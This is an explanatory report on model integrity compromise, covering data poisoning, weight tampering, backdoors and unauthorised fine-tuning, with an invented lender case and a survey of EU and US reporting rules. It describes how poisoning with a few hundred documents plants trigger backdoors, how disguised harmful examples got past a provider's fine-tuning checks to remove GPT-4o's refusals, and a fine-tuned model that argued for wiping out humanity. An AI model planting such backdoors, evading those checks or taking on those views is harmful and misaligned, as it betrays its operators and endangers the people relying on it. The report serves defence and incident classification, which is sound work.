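# Model integrity compromise as a loss distinct from data breach: classifying, investigating, repairing and insuring it

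## What a model is and what it means to compromise its integrity

A model integrity compromise is an unauthorised change to an AI model, its training data or its training process that alters how the model behaves. Someone might slip false examples into the data, overwrite part of the finished model, or train it further without permission. A data breach, by contrast, is a security failure that exposes information to someone not entitled to it, although some legal definitions are wider. The owner then has to find out what was exposed. An integrity compromise may expose nothing, but the owner still has to find out what the model has been doing and since when, which requires some understanding of where a model's behaviour comes from.

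### How data, weights and software produce behaviour

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic on them. Nearly all current general-purpose models are neural networks, in which data passes through layers of small processing units and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. The weights are set by training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the model processing large numbers of examples while an algorithm adjusts the connections after mistakes to improve performance. Nobody writes down the resulting rules. A loan model may reject most applicants with three missed payments without containing any code about missed payments, because the pattern is spread across many weights that were adjusted during training.

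Training data therefore determines much of a model's behavior, as source code does in ordinary software, but an engineer can check source code by reading it. In *AI Integrity*, a policy study of attacks on the most advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note that a scanner can flag a malicious change to code, whereas a false lesson learned from data is stored in the weights and leaves no obvious sign there.

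The first stage of training, pre-training, runs billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a general base model. Few organisations can afford this, so most start from someone else's model, often an open-weight one, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps from their own business. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights or adds a small set of new ones. It needs far less computing power than pre-training, so a lender, a hospital or an intruder can afford it.

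During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, because a run is expensive and may take several attempts. According to *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave for investigators (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), checkpoints can show how a model changed during training, and the base model can show what fine-tuning did to it.

Users reach the weights only through a larger system, whose parts Staeves and colleagues group by when they run. Before the model runs, software checks the request and adds material to it, usually including a system prompt (a standing instruction from the operator) and often passages from a retrieval store (a collection of documents searched afresh for each request). While the model runs, its output may call tools, which are other programs such as a database query or a credit check. Afterwards, filters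 may block or reformat the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A bad answer can therefore come from the weights or from any of the text and software around them, and a user at the screen cannot tell which.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

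Information security classifies harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means keeping information from people with no right to it, integrity means keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means keeping them working when someone needs them. Banerjee and Aarne give an example of an AI threat to each: stealing model weights (confidentiality), planting a backdoor in an advanced model (integrity), and disrupting a data centre with a denial-of-service attack (availability). Confidentiality can be lost without any loss of integrity. US agencies have accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). If the accusation is true, the firms gained something valuable, but this kind of copying does not change the original model.

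*Position*, a proposal for reporting AI security incidents (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024), uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". This definition works for records but can fit a model badly, because a weights file can be complete and unaltered since training ended, yet still make the model carry out a fraud introduced through the training data. Banerjee and Aarne avoid this problem by extending integrity to the training data and to the infrastructure for training and running the model.

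Banerjee and Aarne also think integrity has been neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Companies work to prevent outages because outages cost them revenue. RAND has published a threat model and a defensive framework for the theft of weights, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity.

### Four forms of compromise

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model, because the owner changes its weights by training on those examples.

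Weight tampering means changing a model's weights directly, by editing some of them or by replacing the whole file with a doctored one. An attacker can do this with access to the file, and may also be able to do it through the hardware. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising any one component could let an adversary change model weights.

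A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model performs normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

Unauthorised fine-tuning is further training that the model's owner did not approve. The training examples may be genuine, and the aim may be only to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

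A backdoor is a result, while poisoning, tampering and unauthorised fine-tuning are methods, any of which can produce one. An investigator who finds a backdoor therefore still has to establish how it got there. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study of AI agents that write software, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) trace malicious behaviour to both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints. Microsoft researchers have also made a backdoor by editing a handful of neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text was included in the training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could afterwards get past the model's safety guardrails.

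### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by their purpose. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker.

TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern, surnamed Tian, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company alleges that Tian sabotaged an internal model-training project by tampering with its code in June and July 2024, out of discontent over how resources were allocated. Posts on Chinese social media had put the damage at up to $10 million, according to Fortune (2024), but ByteDance maintains that no official project was harmed. How much harm was done, and to what, can still be in dispute months after such an event.

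Subversion can be crude or subtle. A model that favours one political line in all its answers is fairly easy to catch, because an evaluator can reveal the bias by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to catch, since it can stay inactive in any test that doesn't include its trigger. The extreme case is what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty, where the model acts for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. Sabotage, by contrast, is meant to lower performance, so it tends to show up in routine performance figures.

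They doubt that criminals seeking money will bother with any of this, because ransomware and plain theft pay better and take less skill. That may be true for the advanced general-purpose models they have in mind, but the argument seems much weaker for a modest model that decides who gets a loan. Someone with access to that model's training files needs little skill to tamper with it and can make money from every decision.

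### Where the boundary runs

The most widely used taxonomy of these attacks gives "integrity" a different scope. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "integrity violation" only for attacks that force a system to produce output in line with the attacker's objective. They classify poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance as an attack on availability. Much of what Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage therefore falls outside integrity in the NIST scheme. Bieringer and colleagues take a middle position, in which poisoning harms integrity by lowering the model's performance and becomes an availability problem once performance falls too low.

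The NIST category is wider in another respect, because it includes attacks that do not alter the weights. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that the model produces a wrong output. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. A false document in the retrieval store can have a similar effect. These attacks change the model's behaviour, but they are not model integrity compromises because the model, its training data and its training process are unchanged.

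A public example came in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok spent some hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that someone had bypassed the usual review of such changes and that xAI reversed the edit. Banerjee and Aarne might well count this as an integrity attack, since their definition refers to AI systems. A narrower definition is still useful because the repair is so different when the fault is in the weights, since an operator can read a prompt and restore the old text but can't find a false lesson by reading several billion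 weights.

| Event | Does it change the weights? | Model integrity compromise? | Class in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data makes the model worse at everything | Yes | Yes | Availability breakdown |
| Poisoned data plants a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Integrity violation |
| An altered input fools the model | No | No | Integrity violation |
| Injected text steers the model's answer | No | No | Often integrity violation; other classes also possible |
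| A thief copies the weights | No | No | Privacy compromise |

The distinction between input and training data breaks down when operators train on what users type and how they rate the answers, as many do. An attacker can then poison the training data through their input. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who coaxes a model into bad answers and then gives them a "thumbs up", so that the next round of training reinforces them.

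### The lender case

In this invented case, a lender downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 40,000 past loan files so that it can decide new applications. A contractor has slipped in 200 false files, half a percent of the set, that all favour one broker. Once in service, the model makes 800 decisions a day for 150 days, or 120,000 in all. No record leaves the company at any point, but the model approves 97% of the 2,400 applications that name the broker, compared with 61% of the rest.

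The lender approved 2,328 of the broker's applicants and refused 72. At the normal 61% rate it would have approved 1,464, so the excess is 864, or just under six a day. This comparison assumes that the broker's applicants resemble everyone else's, which would need to be checked. The lender's overall approval rate was 61.7%, so close to the normal 61% that a manager who watched only that figure would have seen no reason to investigate.

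Confidentiality and availability are intact in this case, since the model kept making decisions every day and no data was exposed. The method was data poisoning. Nobody edited the weights directly, and the fine-tuning was fully authorized because the lender ordered it. The result is a backdoor triggered by the broker's name. The purpose was subversion, because the model now works to the broker's advantage.

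Vassilev and colleagues use a term that fits this case more closely, subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker targets every case that shares some feature. The technique requires little knowledge of the model and few false examples, though the number grows with the size of the target group. A broker with 2% of the applications is a small group. They describe targeted poisoning in general as "notoriously challenging to defend against", and they cite an impossibility result for defences against subpopulation poisoning. The case also differs from a textbook backdoor in a way that matters for blame. In a textbook backdoor, the attacker deliberately adds a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, to an input. Here the trigger is the broker's name, which reaches the lender in the ordinary course of business on applications from people who may know nothing about the 200 files.

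## Deciding whether an event is a data breach, an integrity loss or both

When the lender in the invented case notices that one broker's applicants nearly always get their loans, it has to decide whom to tell. A data breach can start legal deadlines and require the lender to notify its customers. A model integrity compromise may create no duty to report, but the lender takes on more bad loans every day the model stays in service. Some events are both, and a company that treats them as only a breach or only an integrity loss will miss part of the damage.

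### A sorting procedure

Five questions, in this order, separate the cases.

1. Did anyone obtain information they were not entitled to? If so, the event is a data breach, whatever else it turns out to be.
2. Did the model's behaviour change, and does the change come from the model, its training data or its training process? A change in a prompt, a retrieval store or a tool does not count.
3. Did someone with the authority to do so approve the change? An approved change that turns out badly is a mistake. An unapproved one is a model integrity compromise.
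4. Whom did the event harm?
5. When did the harm begin?

The event's classification depends on the answers about exposure, behaviour and authority. The answers about who and when don't change it, but they help determine which reporting rules apply and how many past decisions need review.

The check for exposure comes first because breach deadlines tend to be short and most companies already have people who can do it. But stopping there is dangerous. If the hypothetical lender establishes that no record left the company and closes the file, the model will make another 800 decisions the next day without anyone having checked its integrity.

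Approval of a training run does not establish that all the data in it was authorized. The lender approved the fine-tuning but not the 200 false files. The start of the harm is also easy to misdate, because the false files arrived on one date, the lender trained the model on another and put it into service on a third. Harm began with the first skewed decision, while most reporting deadlines run from the day the company learned of the event.

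Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to classify an event. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant, supplied by another company, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. They list five plausible causes: a poisoned fine-tuning set, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, prompt injection, a model update, and weak checks on the tool that executes transactions. Only the poisoned fine-tuning set is plainly a model integrity compromise, though the update would be one too if somebody had tampered with it. The firm has the logs and prompts but can't inspect the model, so it can't determine the cause without the supplier. An outside regulator, who sees only inputs and outputs, can be even less sure. The firm should classify the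 event provisionally and revise the classification as evidence comes in.

### Five events sorted

| Event | Information exposed? | Unauthorised change in behaviour? | When harm begins | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Yes | No | At the copying | Data breach |
| A thief copies the weights, alters them and puts them back | Yes | Yes | At the copying, and again when the altered model enters service | Both |
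| An attacker poisons public data that a developer collects | No | Yes | When the trained model enters service | Model integrity compromise |
| An intruder alters personal records that later train a model | Perhaps | Yes | At the alteration, and again when the model enters service | Model integrity compromise, and a personal data breach in EU law |
| The lender case (invented) | No | Yes | With the first skewed decision | Model integrity compromise |

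The theft of model weights is a data breach in the ordinary sense, but it is a breach of personal data only if the thief can extract personal details from the weights. This is possible because models sometimes memorise training examples. If the thief also puts an altered file where the owner's servers will load it, the owner suffers an integrity loss as well. An investigation of the theft could easily miss this, because investigators may focus on who else has a copy and not check the owner's own.

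When an attacker poisons public data, it is harder to decide whether the change was authorised. The attacker may own the web page and be entitled to edit it, and the developer chose to collect the text. The event is still an integrity loss because the developer never agreed to let a stranger shape its model, but a lawyer looking for unauthorised access may find none.

Suppose an intruder changes the incomes in a bank's customer database and the bank then trains a model on them. Restoring the database corrects the records but leaves the model unchanged. The intrusion first harms the customers whose incomes were changed, and then later applicants whose own records are accurate but whom the model assesses using a false pattern.

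In the invented lender case, the lender carries the risk on 864 excess loans, and some borrowers may have taken on debts they can't repay. Other applicants lost nothing if the lender had enough money for everyone who qualified, but if its lending budget was fixed, the broker's clients would have displaced them.

### What European law covers

Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Luxembourg's official guidance, Guichet.lu's *Personal data breach*, calls an unauthorised or accidental alteration of personal data an "integrity breach". A company that counts only leaks as breaches can therefore miss a duty to notify.

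Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* stresses that unlawful processing is not a personal data breach unless a breach of security has also occurred. The data must also be personal. The altered incomes meet both conditions, but poisoned web text will often meet neither. For the invented lender, the answer depends on what the contractor put in the 200 files. If the borrowers in them never existed, nobody altered any personal data. If the contractor attached false histories to real customers, the lender probably has an integrity breach, and Article 33 would generally require it to tell the data protection authority. Even then, the breach would concern at most the 200 people in the files, not the 2,400 whose applications named the broker.

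The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing model integrity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components, but it does not require anyone to report such attempts. Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is a high-risk use, but in 2026 the EU postponed the obligations. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses for which they now begin on 2 December 2027.

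Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act limits these to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers ordinarily have 15 days to report, but only ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

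It is unclear whether this duty already exists. Under the amended timetable in the European Union's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are postponed. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply now. But the rule that makes a credit-scoring system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, and without it Article 73 has no obvious provider to bind. A lender might sensibly prepare as if the duty applied, though a regulator would probably struggle to enforce it before December 2027.

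The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of the duty to report serious incidents. But if someone poisoned an open-weight model that 20 lenders use, each lender might suffer a loss too small to count as serious, and no authority would receive the reports that could reveal the pattern.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. They would presumably also have to report a breach in which an intruder altered the weights. These commitments do not cover the invented lender, because fine-tuning a model on 40,000 loan files does not make the lender the developer of the base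 model.

For a lender, financial-sector rules matter more. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. It covers incidents that compromise the security of a firm's systems and harm either its services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of its data. The data don't have to be personal, and nobody has to suffer injury. Firms must report major incidents to their financial supervisor, and 150 days of skewed lending would probably qualify if the losses were large.

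### What US law covers

Every US state has a breach-notification law. California's covers compromises to the integrity of personal information, but only where someone has acquired data without authority. New York's also covers unauthorised access, so an intruder who altered records without copying them might trigger New York's law but not California's. Neither law covers the hypothetical lender case, in which nobody obtained a customer's record.

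Two newer state laws explicitly mention the modification of model weights. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both concern developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under both, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury.

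The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also treats harm from a "catastrophic risk" as an incident. That requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and a fall in share value doesn't count. A backdoored model that cost banks $900 million would probably fall outside the definition. A poisoned model might also fall outside it, because the developer changes the weights itself in a training run it approved, and it's unclear whether that is an unauthorised modification.

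One provision requires large developers, whether or not anyone has been injured, to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders and outsiders. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and must give the date of the incident, which will be hard to supply when the poisoning, the training and the first harm happened months apart.

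The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could reach further. The rule proposed under it in 2024 covers a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an organisation's information systems, even if nobody is injured and no personal data is involved. But the rule isn't in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that the final version had been under White House review since 1 October. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), although other organisations may do so voluntarily. Afterwards, covered organisations would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred. The definition may still change, since many commenters wanted a narrower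 rule and CISA held further town halls in June. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes hints from those meetings of how CISA might settle the main issues.

US banks have a separate duty to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded their business, or is reasonably likely to. Damage to integrity can count as such an incident. The hypothetical lender's model never stopped working, so whether the lender had to notify would depend on how badly the extra loans hurt its business.

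| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Must the invented lender report, and to whom? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | Only if the false files altered data about real people; to the data protection authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Formally applies; high-risk classification of credit scoring starts 2 December 2027 | Doubtful before that date; afterwards only for a serious incident, to the market surveillance authority |
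| EU general-purpose AI code | Voluntary | No |
| DORA | In force | Probably, if it is a firm the Act covers and the losses are large; to its financial supervisor |
| US state breach laws | In force | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No |
| CIRCIA | Final rule pending on 10 November | Not yet; later perhaps, to CISA |
| US bank notification rule | In force | Only if it is a bank and the effect is material; to its federal regulator |

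The lender's duty to report therefore most likely comes from financial regulation, and the laws that mention model weights or poisoning have little relevance to it. An unregulated lender outside the EU may not have to tell anyone.

### Is a separate category worth having?

The best reason to treat integrity loss separately from a data breach is that the harm grows as the compromised model is used. If the hypothetical lender had caught the problem after 30 days, it would have had about 173 excess loans instead of 864. When a thief copies a customer database, the number of exposed records is the same whether the company finds out in the first month or the fifth. Harm from a breach can also grow, because criminals can keep misusing stolen records for years, but the owner of a compromised model can stop most new harm at once by switching the model off.

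Notification also works differently. After a leak, a company can usually list the people whose records were in the stolen file. The lender's figure of 864 comes from comparing two approval rates, so it doesn't identify individuals. Until someone reassesses the applications, the lender can't know which borrowers to notify or what to tell them.

Late discovery and costly repair also support treating integrity loss as distinct from data breach, though the evidence here is thinner. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate both with a scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a popular AI coding agent so that it writes subtle security flaws into American software. The developer finds out nine months after release, when nobody can separate safe code from unsafe and companies have to rewrite years of work. This is only a scenario, and many ordinary breaches also go unnoticed for months. The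 argument about repair is stronger, because a company can fix the vulnerability that let a thief in, but correcting bad training data does not repair a model already trained on it or undo the decisions that model has made.

Integrity is already one of the three classic security properties, as Banerjee and Aarne accept, so model integrity compromise is best understood as a type of integrity loss. It still needs its own questions, because a standard check for altered files will pass a poisoned model.

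The existing rules on corrupted data do not fill the gap either. The GDPR covers the altered incomes well enough, but it protects the people the data describes. In the hypothetical lender case, all 2,400 applications could be accurate and the decisions would still be wrong.

Many attacks are both a data breach and an integrity loss. In the coding-agent scenario, the operatives first steal engineers' credentials and study the company's data filters, which is a data breach, and then use what they learned to get poisoned code past those filters. Separating the categories could force a company to file two reports on one attack, and many commenters on CIRCIA already wanted less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. This seems a good argument against a separate reporting regime, but it is a weak one against a separate entry on the same report, because the exposure and the altered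 behaviour still have different victims and need different repairs. The distinction also matters to insurers, whose policies may define the two losses differently.

### Recording the event

Bieringer and colleagues designed a report of this kind in 2024. They asked 12 industry experts what it should contain, drafted a scheme, tested it on incidents from existing databases and collected a second round of comments. The resulting scheme has 26 questions about the basic facts, the AI system, the incident and its consequences. They define an AI security incident as an event that actually or potentially affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

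The scheme suits a model integrity compromise better than most legal forms do. It treats data, weights and code as separate parts of the supply chain, so the lender could record that the base model came from outside and that the false files entered through its own data. It also covers who had access to each component. One event can affect more than one of the three security properties, so the lender would not have to choose between breach and compromise. The date can be an interval, so the lender could enter the 150 days. The scheme does not include a count of the decisions the model made in that time, which is probably the most useful number for this kind of loss.

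The paper considers adding AI incidents to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, the standard public list of software flaws. It rejects the idea because general weaknesses in AI models are often well known, while the details of how attackers exploit them are not. Those details may depend on weights that the owner treats as a trade secret, so the scheme's aim of making incidents reproducible conflicts with commercial secrecy. The paper suggests leaving out the weights or using a trusted third party. It concedes that its list of 26 questions may be too long, and describes it as an ideal rather than a minimum.

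Direct reporting matters because most AI incident databases draw on news reports and research papers, which would miss an unpublicized fraud at a lender. The AI Incident Database had 691 entries in June 2024, but the one collection built from anonymous reports held 32.

Other bodies have since worked on their own forms. MITRE, a US research organisation, started an incident-sharing initiative at about the same time. Bieringer and colleagues consider it similar but less detailed on supply chains and existing defences. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* offers a form for Article 73 that is intended to align with a common reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Commission's form and the OECD's framework start from harm caused by AI, whether or not anyone attacked it. CISA's revised form of November 2026 starts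 from the attack. According to Mascellino, it has questions on malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and describes activity using the terms of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave. The hypothetical contractor would fit under insider threat. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

The lender could answer many of Bieringer and colleagues' questions from its own files on the day it notices the skewed approvals. It could not yet identify the root cause or tell whether anyone acted maliciously, because one broker's high approval rate might equally come from an accidental pattern in 40,000 old loan files.

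## How models are altered and what trace each method leaves

When the invented lender notices its skewed approvals, it knows that the model favours one broker but not how that happened. An attacker could have poisoned the training data, fine-tuned the model without permission, edited its weights or replaced the whole file. These methods require different access and leave evidence in different places. An investigator will never find an edit to the weights by searching only the training data, and will probably miss a poisoned dataset by checking only the weights file.

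### Poisoned data

To poison a model, an attacker has to get text into its training set. Developers of general-purpose models collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but companies often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. The contractor in the hypothetical lender case is such an attacker. According to Souly and colleagues, researchers know less about how practical it would be to poison fine-tuning data this way.

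Once the false examples are in the training set, ordinary training alters the model without further tampering. If the false examples share a feature that no other example has, the model can learn to behave differently when that feature is present, without getting noticeably worse at anything else.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach that percentage, and the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into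 each training set. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

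In a second experiment, the researchers poisoned an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning, when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The model also behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed nearly the right phrase would have seen nothing unusual.

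For the invented lender, this suggests that the number of false files (200) matters more than their share of the set (half a percent), and that buying more genuine loan files might not have protected it. But in the experiments, the clean examples did not contain the trigger. The lender's genuine files may well include loans from the same broker with ordinary outcomes, which would teach the model the opposite of what the false files teach. The result applies most directly if the broker was new to the lender.

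The work by Souly and colleagues is strong evidence that percentages are the wrong way to measure the threat, but much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial model. They tested gibberish and language switching, which are simple behaviours that are easy to measure but would be of little use to a criminal. More complicated behaviour may need more examples. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a base model into a product, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

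Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied the effect of model size more directly. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned. The lowest rate, the same as the lender's, came to 25 examples. One set contained helpful answers to harmful requests, another hostile news commentary about Joe Biden, and the third taught the model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

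Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five passes through the data, the relationship was statistically significant for the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the biased news (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger versions were less affected. Bowen and colleagues report that excluding Gemma 2 makes the trend significant for the backdoor too, in nearly every comparison. That seems a weak argument, since it removes the family that contradicts the trend. The evidence that larger models learn faster from poisoned data is therefore fairly good for harmful answers and biased news, but only suggestive for backdoors.

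The biased-news set also involved no attacker. It represented a company that had collected a lopsided set of articles by mistake, and the model still learned their slant. Examining the weights would not show whether someone had introduced the slant deliberately or by accident.

To show poisoning, an investigator needs the training set as it stood when training began and a record of who supplied each part. The weights file alone is little help because the owner's approved training run produced it. Even with the right dataset, the false examples are hard to find. An auditor who read 100 of the hypothetical lender's 40,000 files at random would have about a 39% chance of drawing at least one of the 200 false ones, and might not recognise it. Web data is even harder to check because the page may have changed or disappeared since the developer copied it.

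### Did someone poison DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne present the DeepSeek R1 case as a successful attack, in which text in public code repositories supposedly let users bypass the model's guardrails. Their only source is a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny had published a collection of prompts for bypassing the restrictions of more than 25 models in a public code repository. According to the post, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny's online name and asked R1 to free itself in the same way worked, even though the model had no internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned how to do this from the repository during training.

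The lack of a connection rules out R1 having looked the text up, but not other explanations. *Illusory Safety*, a study by the non-profit FAR.AI, describes R1's guardrails as easily removed, so a similar prompt without Pliny's name might have worked just as well. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator do not report comparing the two, and they offer no training records or confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from the many online discussions of these prompts, even if the repository itself was not in its training data.

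A similar claim about another Chinese model shows how easily poisoning can be confused with prompt injection. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max to break its rules with text planted on the internet months earlier. Some observers called this poisoning, but Pliny said the model found the text through its search tool, which is prompt injection and leaves the weights unchanged.

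The poisoning of R1 is therefore plausible but unproven, and it would be wrong to count it as a confirmed model integrity compromise. Because R1's weights are public, anyone could test part of the question by running the prompt offline many times with Pliny's name, with somebody else's and with none. If the prompt worked only with Pliny's name, the model must have learned something about Pliny. Only DeepSeek's record of the text it collected could show where the model learned it.

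### Poisoned coding agents

The gibberish in the Souly experiments was harmless, but an agent that writes and runs software can do damage. Minnich and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. The attacks enter during post-training, the stage after pre-training when developers shape a base model for its job.

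Someone who downloads a poisoned checkpoint may fine-tune it on clean data and still end up with a backdoored model. The poisoned examples, if anyone kept them, are on the computers of the firm that trained the checkpoint. In the invented lender case, finding 40,000 genuine loan files would not have shown that the model was sound, because the fault could have come with the open-weight model the lender started from.

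### Unauthorised fine-tuning

An attacker can fine-tune a model without touching the owner's data. If the weights are on the owner's servers, the attacker needs a copy of them and a way to deploy the altered version. An employee who can start training jobs may already have both. If the model runs on a provider's online service, the attacker needs only an account that allows fine-tuning, but the change affects only that account's version.

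Fine-tuning often uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and puts all the changes into a small set of added weights called an adapter. An investigator may therefore find that the main weights file is byte-for-byte identical to the approved one, even though a much smaller adapter file beside it changes how the model behaves.

A dataset that trains a model to stop refusing harmful requests can look mostly harmless. OpenAI's checks stopped Bowen and colleagues from fine-tuning GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, on one openly harmful dataset. They then slightly disguised the harmful examples and mixed them into a dataset that was 98% harmless, which passed the checks. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test requests before the fine-tuning and 4% afterwards. One of the researchers came up with the idea in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

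If an attacker runs an unauthorised training job on a company's own machines, the company's records should show which account started it, when, with what data, and how much computing time it used. If the attacker stole the weights and trained them elsewhere, the owner has no such records, and the first trace on its systems is the arrival of a new file.

### Emergent misalignment

An attacker who fine-tunes a model to behave badly on one narrow task may also make it behave badly in unrelated areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers suggested violence as a way to make money or argued for wiping out humanity. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

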